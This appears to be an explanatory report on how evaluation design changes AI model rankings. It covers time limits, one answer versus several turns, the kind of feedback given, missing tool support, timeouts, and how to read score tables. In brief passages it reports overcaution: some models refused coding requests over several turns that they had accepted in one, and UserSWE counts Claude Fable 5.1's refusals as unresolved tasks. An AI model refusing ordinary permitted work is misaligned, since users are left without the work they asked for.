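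*OWE-Bench* is also likely to show larger effects from time limits than ordinary engineering work would. It excluded any task on which a leading agent's average score reached two thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling, so the remaining tasks leave models plenty of room to improve with extra time. Only 8 of the 26 tasks are software engineering, and the crossing between Astra's and Fable's scores is in the average over all 26.

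On short problems, a time limit is more likely to affect scores by cutting off answers than by changing how a model plans. Cutoffs can favour a model that writes less or runs on a faster server, but only if the limit is tight compared with the time an answer takes. If two models normally finish in two minutes, raising the limit from one hour to eight won't change their scores.

On a short test with close scores, a few timeouts can also change the ranking. On the 800 functions of CRUXEval, first and third place differed by about five functions. If the leader timed out on six that it would otherwise have answered correctly, and the third-placed model lost none, the third-placed model would finish ahead of it. A gap this small, in either direction, is almost no evidence of which model reasons better.

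The sweep therefore shows that a time limit can change which model wins, and by a wide margin, on long, open-ended tasks. For short code-reasoning problems, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a tight limit can reorder models with similar scores. Measuring the effect would require running output prediction or single-answer contest problems at several time limits while telling the models how long they had, and none of these experiments did that.

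## Whether one answer or several turns is the better test

Evaluators also have to choose whether to test a model on one answer or over several turns, and this choice can change rankings even when every model has plenty of time. Its effect is hard to measure because a test with more turns usually also gives the model more computation, more information or a different task.

### Three tests with the same name

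Researchers use "multi-turn" for three kinds of test. In one, the model can run code and read the result before it answers. If its sorting function returns numbers in the wrong order, the model can fix the function first. To do well, it has to choose useful checks and interpret the results correctly.

Another kind of multi-turn test mainly measures how well a model repairs a wrong answer. The model submits an answer, is told that it is wrong and tries again. The feedback may be only the word "incorrect", or it may also include a failing test case or some advice.

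In the remaining kind, a user keeps sending new requirements. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model builds a data-processing tool over 15 rounds. In round 5 the user asks for a different kind of checksum (a short code that reveals whether a file has changed), in round 10 for a new way of recording it, and in round 15 for a change elsewhere in the tool. The final tests cover every requirement that still applies, so the model has to remember which ones those are and avoid breaking working code. A model that reads error messages well may still be bad at this.

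The case for a single answer is that the model has to do all the reasoning itself. Every model also gets the same information, and the evaluator doesn't need a harness, so fewer parts of the setup can affect the score. For some tasks, a single answer without tools is the only sensible test. If a model that has to predict a program's output could run the program, its score would show only that it can use Python.

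The argument for testing over several turns is that hardly anyone writes code in one go. A single-turn test gives the LiveCodeBench program that lacked only one multiplication a zero, the same score it gives a program that comes nowhere near solving the problem.

### Repairing answers and spoiling them

A second turn can raise or lower a score. Let p be the share of problems the model gets right first time, r the share of its wrong answers that it repairs on the second turn, and b the share of its right answers that it spoils. The score after the second turn is

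p + (1 − p)r − pb

Suppose two models never spoil a right answer, so b = 0. The first model gets 50% of problems right on its first answer (p = 0.5) and fixes 10% of its wrong answers on the second (r = 0.1), so it finishes with a score of 0.55. The second model gets 40% right at first (p = 0.4) but fixes 40% of its wrong answers (r = 0.4), so it finishes with 0.64. The second model trails by 10 points after one answer but leads by 9 after two.

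An extra turn raises the score only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. That happens when (1 − p)r is larger than pb, where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is usually right is less likely to meet this condition, because it has few wrong answers to correct. With p = 0.9, r = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the model gains 3 points from corrections and loses 4.5 from spoiled answers, so its score falls by 1.5 points.

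If the model keeps going and r and b stay the same on every turn, its score approaches

r / (r + b)

The formula does not include the accuracy of the first answer. With r = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the score approaches 80% whether the model started at 10% or at 90%. In practice, r probably falls once the model has fixed its easy mistakes, so the first answer still affects the score somewhat. But the more turns a test allows, the more its score depends on how well the model repairs its mistakes.

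Some scoring rules count an attempt as correct if any of its answers was right, which hides b completely. Several of the studies below use such a rule, so they could only find that extra turns help or make no difference.

### Telling the model that it was wrong

McFadyen and colleagues provide a good test of correctness feedback because they ran the same models on the same tasks, with the same token budgets, both with and without feedback. The table shows how much the share of problems solved rose from the first submission to the last one that counted. A problem is treated as solved if any submission was correct.

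| Benchmark | Gain without correctness feedback (points) | Gain with correctness feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

On the two software benchmarks, models could run code before their first submission, so these gains come from resubmitting. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 53% of first submissions were correct. The models eventually repaired about 34% of the rest with feedback and about 27% without it.

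Most of the gain on software therefore didn't depend on the model knowing its answer was wrong. Prompting it to refine the answer or try something different, and giving it more tokens to do so, produced about four-fifths of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro and two-thirds on Terminal-Bench. The effect of feedback was statistically clear on SWE-Bench Pro but not on Terminal-Bench.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, feedback nearly tripled the gain, and the models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of it, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. Many of those submissions were short answers, so the models may have been ruling out guesses. A similar gain on output prediction would be hard to interpret, because a model told that 4 is wrong can try 5 without understanding the program any better. Guessing is much less likely to work in software repair.

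Feedback also helped models on Terminal-Bench decide what to do next. They got 90% of their gain within five submissions with feedback, but needed 14 without it.

The later submissions also used more tokens, so these gains don't show that revising an answer is better than starting over. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues found in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2025) that on programming-contest problems, several turns could do worse than independent single answers with the same amount of sampling. A model revising its own failed program may keep the mistaken idea behind it, while a fresh attempt can start with a better one.

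McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long one and found that the advantage of the short attempts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. They tested only six models, but the trend suggests that models are getting better at abandoning a bad approach without a restart.

### How much the feedback reveals

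The content of the feedback can matter more than the number of turns. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten turns of feedback on each of 1,140 Python problems and varied the information the models received between turns. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four models solved at any point.

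| Model | One answer | Compiler messages only | Compiler messages and all test results | Compiler messages and expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 50.8 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.4 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 35.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 82.8 |

Extra turns did not improve these four models' scores when the only feedback was compiler messages, because their programs rarely had errors a compiler detects. Test results helped the larger models a lot but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B very little. With expert advice, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from 35.2% to 82.8%, far above GPT-4o's 50.8% with one answer.

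That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o, which played the expert, had access to the correct solution when it wrote its advice. Han and colleagues checked that the advice didn't leak the solution's code, but advice can explain what to do without quoting code. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired about 73% of its wrong answers with this help and under 4% with test results alone. Its high score therefore mostly reflects how well it followed instructions, whereas GPT-4o's 50.8% reflects what it could work out by itself.

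Giving both models the same feedback makes the comparison fairer, but their order can still change. GPT-4o scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-4 on first answers but 7.4 points lower with expert advice. In the formula, GPT-4 had a lower p but a higher r, since it repaired about 81% of its wrong answers, while GPT-4o repaired about 64%.

Han and colleagues also built a version in which every model receives the same recorded programs and feedback, taken from a weak model's attempts, instead of repairing its own programs. With expert advice, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on it, at 85.9% and 86.2%. GPT-4's lead in the live version may therefore have come partly from the programs it wrote and the advice given on them. The two versions still ranked the models similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

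More feedback can lower a model's score. Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the problems with compiler messages and expert advice, but 57.1% when it also received all the test results. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble using complicated feedback. Giving every model the same detailed feedback may therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

### From near zero to 30%

One of the largest gains from extra turns is on logic puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on grid puzzles such as Sudoku, where a few rules determine a unique solution. In the single-turn version, the model had to give every move in one response. In the multi-turn version, it could make moves, start again, and call a tool that checked the board and reported any broken rule, such as two shaded squares touching.

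Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking (a setting that lets it reason at length before answering) solved one of 300 puzzles in a single response. With several turns, it solved nine of a set of 30 puzzles, none of which it had solved in a single response.

A single-turn test would have missed a large improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Without extended thinking, both models scored 0.3% with one answer, but with several turns Opus 4.5 scored 3.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 30.0%. When a task is so hard that nearly every model scores zero with one answer, allowing more turns can reveal differences between models.

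But the turns also gave the model feedback on its mistakes from the rule checker and much more opportunity to reason. Across all models, the median multi-turn attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and attempts by Opus 4.6 without extended thinking cost about $11 each. Extended thinking alone raised Opus 4.6's single-answer score to 27.3% on the full set of 300 puzzles. The turns may therefore have helped partly by giving the model more room to reason, as extended thinking would have. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off solved none of the 30 puzzles even with multiple turns.

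The order of the top models also changed. On the same 84 puzzles, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 24 in one response and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 17. With several turns, Opus solved 28 and GPT-5.2 solved 47.

Technical failures make this reversal hard to trust. On the full set of 300 puzzles, 35% of GPT-5.2's single-answer requests ended without a response, all after one to four hours, which suggests a server limit. In the multi-turn version, half of Opus's runs on the original 30 puzzles ended in a technical error, compared with 28% of GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.2 had more errors than Opus on the puzzles added later. Waugh also ran each test only once, and three of the 51 models couldn't take the multi-turn version because they couldn't call tools.

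### One request split into three

Extra turns generally lower scores when they add new instructions instead of help. This could be partly because the task becomes harder, so the best comparison keeps the final task the same. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* by splitting each of 792 coding tasks across three messages. They used the same tests to check whether the final code was correct and secure.

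Each request had three multi-turn versions. For a function that runs system commands, for example, the user could start by asking for commands that take no arguments, then one argument, then any number. In the second version, the user asked for one fixed command and then changed their mind. In the third, the user asked the model to reorganise its code along the way.

GPT-5 produced correct and secure code for 51.4% of tasks when it received the whole request at once. It scored 34.9% when the user added features step by step, 40.0% when the user changed their mind and 44.3% when the user asked it to reorganise the code. Claude Opus 4 scored 51.9% with the whole request at once, and 30.8%, 41.7% and 47.7% respectively in the other three cases.

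Rawal and colleagues tested whether a longer conversation alone lowers scores. In their control, the first two messages were about unrelated tasks and the third contained the whole request. On one part of the benchmark, o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single message, 58% in the control and 38.7% when the user added features step by step. The model had trouble combining requests that depended on each other, and the drop wasn't due to the length of the conversation.

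Some of the drop may come from the grading. The largest drops came when the user added features step by step. In that setup, Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three turns before testing it, so leftover code from an early turn could interfere with a correct final version. Some models also refused requests over several turns that they had accepted in one, but for Claude Sonnet 4 this happened in 2.7% of cases, too few to explain most of its drop.

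Splitting the request lowered scores a lot but left the order of the models broadly the same. Averaged over the three versions, Claude Opus 4 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 39.7%, so they were as close as they had been with one message. This suggests that a multi-turn test may not change the ranking, although the models tested were from 2025 and received no feedback on their code.

### One function at a time

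Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find a reversal in *CodeFlowBench*. They split solutions to programming-contest problems into separate functions. In the multi-turn version, the model writes one function per turn and can reuse the ones it has already written. In the single-turn version, it gets descriptions of all the functions and writes them in one response.

On a sample of 1,000 problems, every model scored lower over several turns than with one response. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 37.8% with one response and 20.8% over several turns. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 65.5% and 48.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-5 with one response (46.1% to 37.6%) but lower over several turns (20.5% to 26.5%). With this many problems, neither gap between the two models is likely to be due to chance.

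However, the two versions had different pass conditions. In the multi-turn version, every function had to pass its own tests, and the attempt ended at the first failure. According to the single-turn instructions, the evaluators would test the final function. A program could therefore pass the single-turn version even if a helper function contained a mistake that would have ended a multi-turn attempt, as long as the mistake didn't affect the final result.

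Wang and colleagues checked whether ending attempts early was too harsh. On 100 problems, they replaced each failed function with a correct one and let the model continue. The average number of functions solved per problem rose from 1.19 to 1.35 for Gemini 3, from 0.80 to 0.87 for GPT-5 and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5, so the models rarely got much further even with the correct code. But the check didn't measure how many single-turn programs would have failed the tests for individual functions, which a fair comparison requires.

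The amount of computation may have differed too. The output cap was 5,000 tokens per turn for models that Wang and colleagues used through a provider. If the same cap applied to the single response, a model writing three functions could use 15,000 tokens in the multi-turn version but only 5,000 in the single-turn version.

GPT-5's multi-turn lead came from the problems with more than one function. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5 solved about 30% of these and DeepSeek-R1 about 17%. On the single-function problems, which make up about 28% of the total, DeepSeek-R1 solved 30% and GPT-5 solved 19%. GPT-5 seems to have been better either at building on its own functions or at writing functions that passed their individual tests, but the experiment can't separate the two.

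### Living with earlier code

The requirements change in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, so its multi-turn score comes closest of these to measuring work on a growing project. It has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. It tests thirteen models in the same harness and scores them in two ways.

For the single-round score, the model gets one try at each round and starts from a correct reference solution to the earlier rounds. For the multi-round score, it builds on its own code and stops at its first failure, and every later round scores zero. It makes four such attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it.

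| Model | Single-round score (%) | Multi-round score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first on single rounds and third over many rounds. Its single-round lead over Opus 4.7 is only five rounds out of 227, which could easily be chance. Over many rounds, Opus 4.7 leads it by 10 points, but on only 26 tasks. Opus 4.6 also ran at its default reasoning setting, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at high effort.

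Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two scores to the state of the model's own code. The stopping rule would produce a large gap even if that code caused no trouble at all. If a model has probability q of passing each round and a task has n rounds, its expected score from one attempt is

(q + q² + … + qⁿ) / n

With q = 0.79 and nine rounds, roughly the average task length, this comes to 37%. Taking the best of four attempts raises it to about 74% if the attempts succeed or fail independently, but raises it much less if they tend to fail in the same place. Opus 4.6's score of 44.0% lies between those figures. The model's own code may have made later rounds harder, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

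Shen and colleagues also report that models could solve 57.0% of their failed rounds when they started from the reference solution, and that this share rises above 80% after round 12. But each run stops at its first failure, and there were only 3,657 recorded runs, so most of the 21,234 failed rounds must be ones the model never attempted. Counting those rounds as failures partly explains the rise in later rounds.

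The low scores in later rounds come largely from earlier failures, and the pass rates for each round don't show models getting steadily worse. Averaged over all 13 models, the share of tasks still passing falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5. But among the cases that had passed the previous round, 78% passed round 2, 74% passed round 3, 85% passed round 4 and 93% passed round 5. The higher rates in rounds 4 and 5 don't mean that those rounds are easier, because stronger models and easier tasks are more likely to last that long.

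Shen and colleagues found more direct evidence that models damage their own work. In every group of models, attempts failed most often because the model hadn't met a requirement, but the strongest models also sometimes broke a feature that had worked before. That accounted for 35% of their 17 failures in round 2. A test that ends after one answer can't measure this kind of failure, which is close to b in the formula, except that the model breaks its earlier work while trying to add something new.

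### Choosing the test

One answer without tools is the better test of whether a model understands what a program does. It becomes a poor test when nearly every model scores close to zero, as the Claude models without extended thinking did on the puzzles. The evaluator can then allow more reasoning or use easier problems before adding outside help.

A test with several turns is better for choosing a coding assistant, provided the feedback is something a user would have, such as compiler errors or the results of a project's own tests, rather than advice from someone who has read the solution. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something other than the model can check the answer, which is often possible with code. If the assistant will work on the same project for weeks, the test also needs to include changing requirements, since a model's ability to fix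 a failed test is weak evidence that it will remember an old instruction.

One multi-turn run can often provide both kinds of score if the evaluator keeps every submission. The evaluator can then estimate p from the first submissions, and r and b from the later ones. That estimate of p may be too low as a single-turn score, because a model told it can try again may submit a rougher first draft, much as Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted its pace to the time it had. Allowing only one submission on a sample of the problems would show how large the difference is.

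## What to do when a model cannot take the same test

Some models can take a single-turn test but not a multi-turn one, like the three in Waugh's puzzle tests that couldn't call tools. How the evaluator scores these models can change which model comes first.

### What "no multi-turn support" means

A model may be unable to take the same test because its interface accepts only one message, because it can't call tools, or because its developer trained it mainly on single answers, so it handles long exchanges badly. Only the last of these is a limit of the model itself.

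An evaluator can easily run a multi-turn test through an interface that accepts only one message, because even in an ordinary chat the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. In 2024, METR tested GPT-4o with a harness that sent the model a transcript of everything so far, carried out the next action in its reply, added the result to the transcript and sent it again. Each request can be a single message, but the test is still multi-turn because new information arrives between requests.

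Missing tool support has a similar workaround. The model writes a command as ordinary text, and the harness finds and runs it. This works only if the model writes commands in a form the harness recognises, so either the model or the harness can still cause a failure.

### o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented cases are from late 2024 and early 2025, when several new reasoning models were much better at answering in a single turn than at using tools.

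METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, shortly before their release. The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in a basic harness, although they seemed better than public models at writing code in one step. METR then adapted the harness, for example by having the o1 models advise other models. These agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The advised models contributed to that result, but METR also thought that only a small share of o1-preview's remaining failures reflected fundamental limits. METR had access to o1-preview for about six days and reported that it couldn't confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do.

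The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) says that o1 "does not support code execution or file editing tools". OpenAI therefore tested its models on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it choose its own actions. o1 scored 40.9% and o1-preview 41.3%. For other tasks in the same document, OpenAI used a simple harness that picked Python commands out of the model's text and ran them, so the missing support didn't rule out a multi-turn test.

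Other testers got very different scores from o1 on the same benchmark. The Decoder, a news site, reported an outside test in which o1 solved 30% of the tasks. The co-founder of Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, built an o1 agent that solved 64.6%. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and the agent may have used far more computation per task. Still, o1 officially lacked the tools for this work, and it scored more than twice as high in one setup as in the other.

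The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) had similar trouble with an early version of o1, which made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes ran practice tasks, read the transcripts, adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. With these changes, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 for the next-best model. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to tools might score higher.

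DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case of a limit in the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model, at calling functions and at multi-turn tasks. R1's training in mathematics and coding rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1's weakness at multi-turn tasks is consistent with its loss to GPT-5 over several turns in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

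A model can also have tool support and still fail because of the format. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, reports that o3-mini scored 0% on a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. The model kept trying to call a nonexistent bash tool instead of using Python, even after repeated examples and corrections. OpenAI suspects that this confusion and the long conversations it caused account for much of the low score. Ignoring corrections is a weakness in an agent, but the 0% is poor evidence about whether o3-mini could write the code.

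### Which models still have the problem

Most leading models can now use tools while reasoning. OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini with full tool access in April 2025. DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2, its first model to combine reasoning with tool use, that December.

On the same day, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, a variant that doesn't support tool calls. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a documentation page for the model-running program SGLang, also says that Speciale doesn't support them and is meant only for deep reasoning. Specialised reasoning models like this one are one group that may still need separate treatment.

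Diffusion language models are another example. They fill in and revise many positions in a text at once, instead of writing one token after another. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that none of the diffusion models it tested succeeded on any multi-turn tool-calling task, and that most were more likely than ordinary models to write badly formed calls. But *DLLM Agent* (2026) got diffusion models to work as tool-using agents, and their successful runs involved less backtracking than those of ordinary models, though they were still more prone to errors in the format of tool calls. The complete failure in the first paper's tests therefore doesn't seem to be inherent to diffusion models.

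Some newer models can't take the same test because their providers run the tools and the evaluator can't control them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 research-level mathematics questions. It left Grok 4.7 out of a September re-run because the model answers by running its own series of tool calls, which the evaluators had no way to limit. One test run used more than 9 million input tokens.

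### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose three models take a test with 100 coding problems. Model A solves 50 in one turn and 70 in several. Model B solves 55 in one turn and 60 in several. Model C solves 58 in one turn and can't take the multi-turn test.

| Evaluator's choice | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone in one turn | 50 | 55 | 58 | C, B, A |
| Test each model in its best mode | 70 | 60 | 58 | A, B, C |
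| Use several turns and leave C out | 70 | 60 | – | A, B |
| Use several turns and count C as failing | 70 | 60 | 0 | A, B, C |

Model C solves the most problems without feedback, followed by B and then A. The order reverses when the user can run each model in the way that suits it best. A is therefore the best choice for a developer who wants a coding assistant, and C is the best choice for someone who needs a program from a single request.

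Neither order shows how C would score with several turns. It would score 78 and come first if it gained 20 points from the extra turns, as A did, but it would score 63 and come second if it gained only 5, as B did. The single-turn scores are no basis for choosing between these guesses, since the model with the lowest single-turn score gained the most.

OpenAI's results for o3-mini show a similar reversal. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, 9 points below o1's 48%. With OpenAI's internal tools, o3-mini scored 61%, 13 points above o1's Agentless score. The version of o3-mini tested with tools differed slightly from the one OpenAI was about to release, but that probably doesn't explain the 22-point gain over its Agentless score.

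The scoring rule doesn't explain the gain from tools either. In Agentless, OpenAI gave each model five tries per task and averaged only the tries that produced a code change, unless all five were empty. If two tries are empty, one is correct and two are wrong, the task scores one third instead of one fifth. This rule can only raise the Agentless scores, so it would have made the gain look smaller.

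Testing each model in its best mode depends on somebody finding that mode, so a model can lose the comparison because nobody has built a good harness for it yet. OpenAI reported no score for o1 with the internal tools. The Weights & Biases agent's 64.6% would put o1 back ahead of o3-mini, although the two tests used slightly different sets of tasks and the gap could be due to chance.

Comparing models in different modes can also make a small model look better than a large one. OpenAI published ratings for its two gpt-oss models on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. With a tool, the smaller model scored 2516 and the larger one 2622. Without it, they scored 2230 and 2463. The smaller model with a tool therefore scored 53 points higher than the larger model without one, although it scored 106 points lower when both had the tool and 233 points lower when neither did.

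Evaluators who want a multi-turn test can also choose the simplest setup that every model can use. Vals AI gives every model the same harness with one tool, bash (a standard way to type commands to a computer), so that the score depends mostly on the model. The scores still partly measure skill with bash, since models that do well tend to be good at using it.

### Workarounds, gaps and zeros

When the interface is the obstacle, the best option is usually to resend the whole exchange as one long prompt after each step, as METR did. The evaluator must add each result only after the model has taken the step that produces it. Putting all of a user's messages into the first prompt makes the test different and often easier. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the best models solved about 50% of tasks when they had the full requirements at the start, but only 25% to 27% when a simulated user revealed them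 gradually.

A plain transcript may also disadvantage a model trained on a special format. When DeepSeek tested V3.2 on some tool-use benchmarks, it returned tool results in messages marked as coming from a tool, not from the user, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An evaluator can estimate the disadvantage by testing a model that supports both formats in each of them. A model may still handle a long exchange poorly in the right format. V3.2 often kept rechecking its work until it exceeded its 128,000-token limit, which lowered its scores.

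Leaving a model out avoids inventing a score for it. This is sensible when no workaround exists or when the evaluator can't control the cost, as with Grok 4.7. But readers may assume the top model in the table is the best one available. In the example, A leads the multi-turn table, but C might have beaten it.

Counting a missing result as a failure makes sense if the score is meant to show what a user would get, since a user whose request is refused ends up with no working code. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, counts tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 refused as unresolved and notes that this lowers the model's score. Because the score combines refusals with failed attempts, it is a poor measure of how well Fable can program.

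A zero for C is even less informative, because C never attempted the test. It would rank C below a fourth model that solved 10 problems over several turns, even though C solved 58 in a single turn. But METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that removing failures that seem to be the harness's fault can overestimate a model if the model caused some of them.

Evaluators should therefore decide how to score a model based on why it has trouble with the test. If the interface or tool format prevents a model from taking the test, they should try a workaround before giving it a multi-turn score. If the model can take part but handles long exchanges badly, as DeepSeek-R1 did, the low score is fair.

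### Models that run out of time

A model can also be too slow at its highest reasoning setting to take the same test. In the original Leipzig tests, published in June 2026, Stump and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its highest setting but used lower settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because those three timed out too often at their highest. They ran a failed request up to three times before counting the question as wrong.

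GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the 100 questions, Gemini 15, Claude 13 and DeepSeek 10. Lowering the effort probably helped the three slower models, because an unfinished answer scores nothing. This is similar to testing each model in its best mode, except that the time limit partly determines which mode is best. The results show how many questions each model solved at a setting that usually let it finish, not how many it could solve at full effort with unlimited time. FrontierCS also used uneven reasoning settings, but it did so because companies offer different controls.

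Missing answers were still common when a company called Surge AI ran three of the models 20 times on every question. The percentages in the table's third column leave out runs that produced no answer.

| Model | Correct, out of all runs | Correct, out of runs with an answer | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 49% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 23% | 44 |

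GPT-5.5 ranks first however missing answers are treated. Leaving them out increases Gemini's lead over Claude from 5 points to 26, because Gemini gave no answer in 58% of its runs and Claude in 35%. The larger gap may be misleading because the questions Gemini failed to answer were probably harder than average. Claude also solved more questions at least once than Gemini did.

Running every model with the same tools can cause similar problems. Stump and colleagues turned code execution off for the original single-attempt tests because models with access to it tried to solve questions by brute-force computation, timed out and did worse overall. By September, newer models used code execution much better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with it and 68 without it, though its reasoning effort was also slightly lower in the second case. Without code execution, it gave no answer to 16 questions,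 often because it had used up its token budget on repeated web searches. Even if it had solved all 16, its total would have been 84, still below the 90 it solved with code execution.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had to work without code execution in September because its code tool regularly exceeded the provider's limit on calls. It solved 41 questions and gave no answer to another 41, which counted as unsolved. Its score of 41% is therefore a lower bound on what it might have scored with a working code tool.

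However, a lower effort setting doesn't always reduce a model's score. In the September tests, Stump and colleagues ran three newer Claude models at high effort instead of the maximum, because the maximum used twice as many tokens and produced the same answers.

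## How to report and read a comparison

Running one model at lower effort than another can be fair or misleading, depending on the purpose of the comparison. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to decide on their purpose before they choose benchmarks, settings or a scoring method.

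### Safety, purchasing and research

A safety evaluator wants to know what a model could do for someone with plenty of money and time, so a tight limit defeats the purpose. An example protocol that METR published in March 2024 gives each run a token budget worth at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. When a safety decision requires 95% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold, the evaluator has to repeat the runs until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. Scores at low budgets also matter for safety because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what attackers with little money could do.

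A buyer needs to know how well a model performs at a price they would pay, and the most expensive model is often a poor choice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plotted accuracy against cost on nine benchmarks. On eight of them, the most expensive run was not among those with the best accuracy for their cost.

The test also has to resemble the buyer's use. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) gives the example of NovelQA, a benchmark that gives a model all the questions about a novel at once. In this test, a system that reads the whole novel costs about twice as much as one that looks up relevant passages. But users usually ask one question at a time, so the first system has to process the novel again for each question. It then costs more than 20 times as much as the second, with about the same accuracy.

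A researcher who wants to know why two scores differ should change one thing at a time and keep the harness, machine and limits the same. Dollar costs are less useful here, because prices fall and large companies can charge less for the same work. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends reporting dollar costs for buyers, along with the number of input and output tokens, so that readers can update the cost when prices change. Suppose a run uses 2 million input tokens at $1 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $5 per million, and so costs $2.50. If the input price halves, a buyer who has the token counts can work out that the run now costs $1.50.

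Whatever the purpose, the International Network wants evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants each model's best performance may need to give different models different prompts, as Gupta and colleagues did when some models responded to a tool-use instruction by making empty calls.

### Reading a table with timeouts

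Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems once, under the same time limit.

| Model | Solved | Wrong answer | Timed out | Possible score without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% to 70% |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% to 85% |

If a model solves S of N problems and another C attempts time out without a solution, its score without the limit lies between

S / N and (S + C) / N

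The lower figure is a model's score if every timed-out attempt would have failed even without the limit, and the upper figure is its score if every one would have succeeded. Model A leads by 5 points in the table, but the two ranges overlap, so these numbers don't show which model would lead without the limit. If the same share of both models' timed-out attempts would have succeeded, the models would tie at 62.5% when that share is a quarter, and B would lead at any higher share.

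A's lead would be safe if A had solved more problems than the total B solved or timed out on. For example, if B had solved 55 and timed out on 4, it could have reached at most 59%, still below A's 60%.

These bounds assume that extra time wouldn't make the model fail problems it had already solved. That is reasonable for software repair, where the models McFadyen and colleagues tested kept a correct answer once they had it, but less so for their medical questions. The bounds also assume that attempts with wrong answers would still end that way. This is true if the evaluator only lets the timed-out attempts continue, but a new run with a longer limit may go differently from the start, as Claude Opus 5.5's did on the aircraft task.

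Readers should also check whether the table's timeout count includes attempts that timed out but still passed, as about 12% of timed-out attempts did on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If 4 of B's 30 timeouts had passed, they would already be among its 55 solved problems, so C would be 26 and B's upper bound would be 81%.

Some attempts may be missing from the table. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why attempts failed, they left out about 27% of all attempts because the infrastructure had failed. Suppose an evaluator drops 27 of 100 attempts for this reason and the model solves 44 of the other 73. The reported score is 60%, but the score on all 100 could have been between 44% and 71%.

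An evaluator can narrow the range by letting timed-out attempts continue. Restarting them is less fair, because the model gets a second try at only the problems it failed, which can raise its score even if the extra time makes no difference. If the evaluator can't resume the attempts, they can avoid this bias by running a random sample of all the problems at the longer limit.

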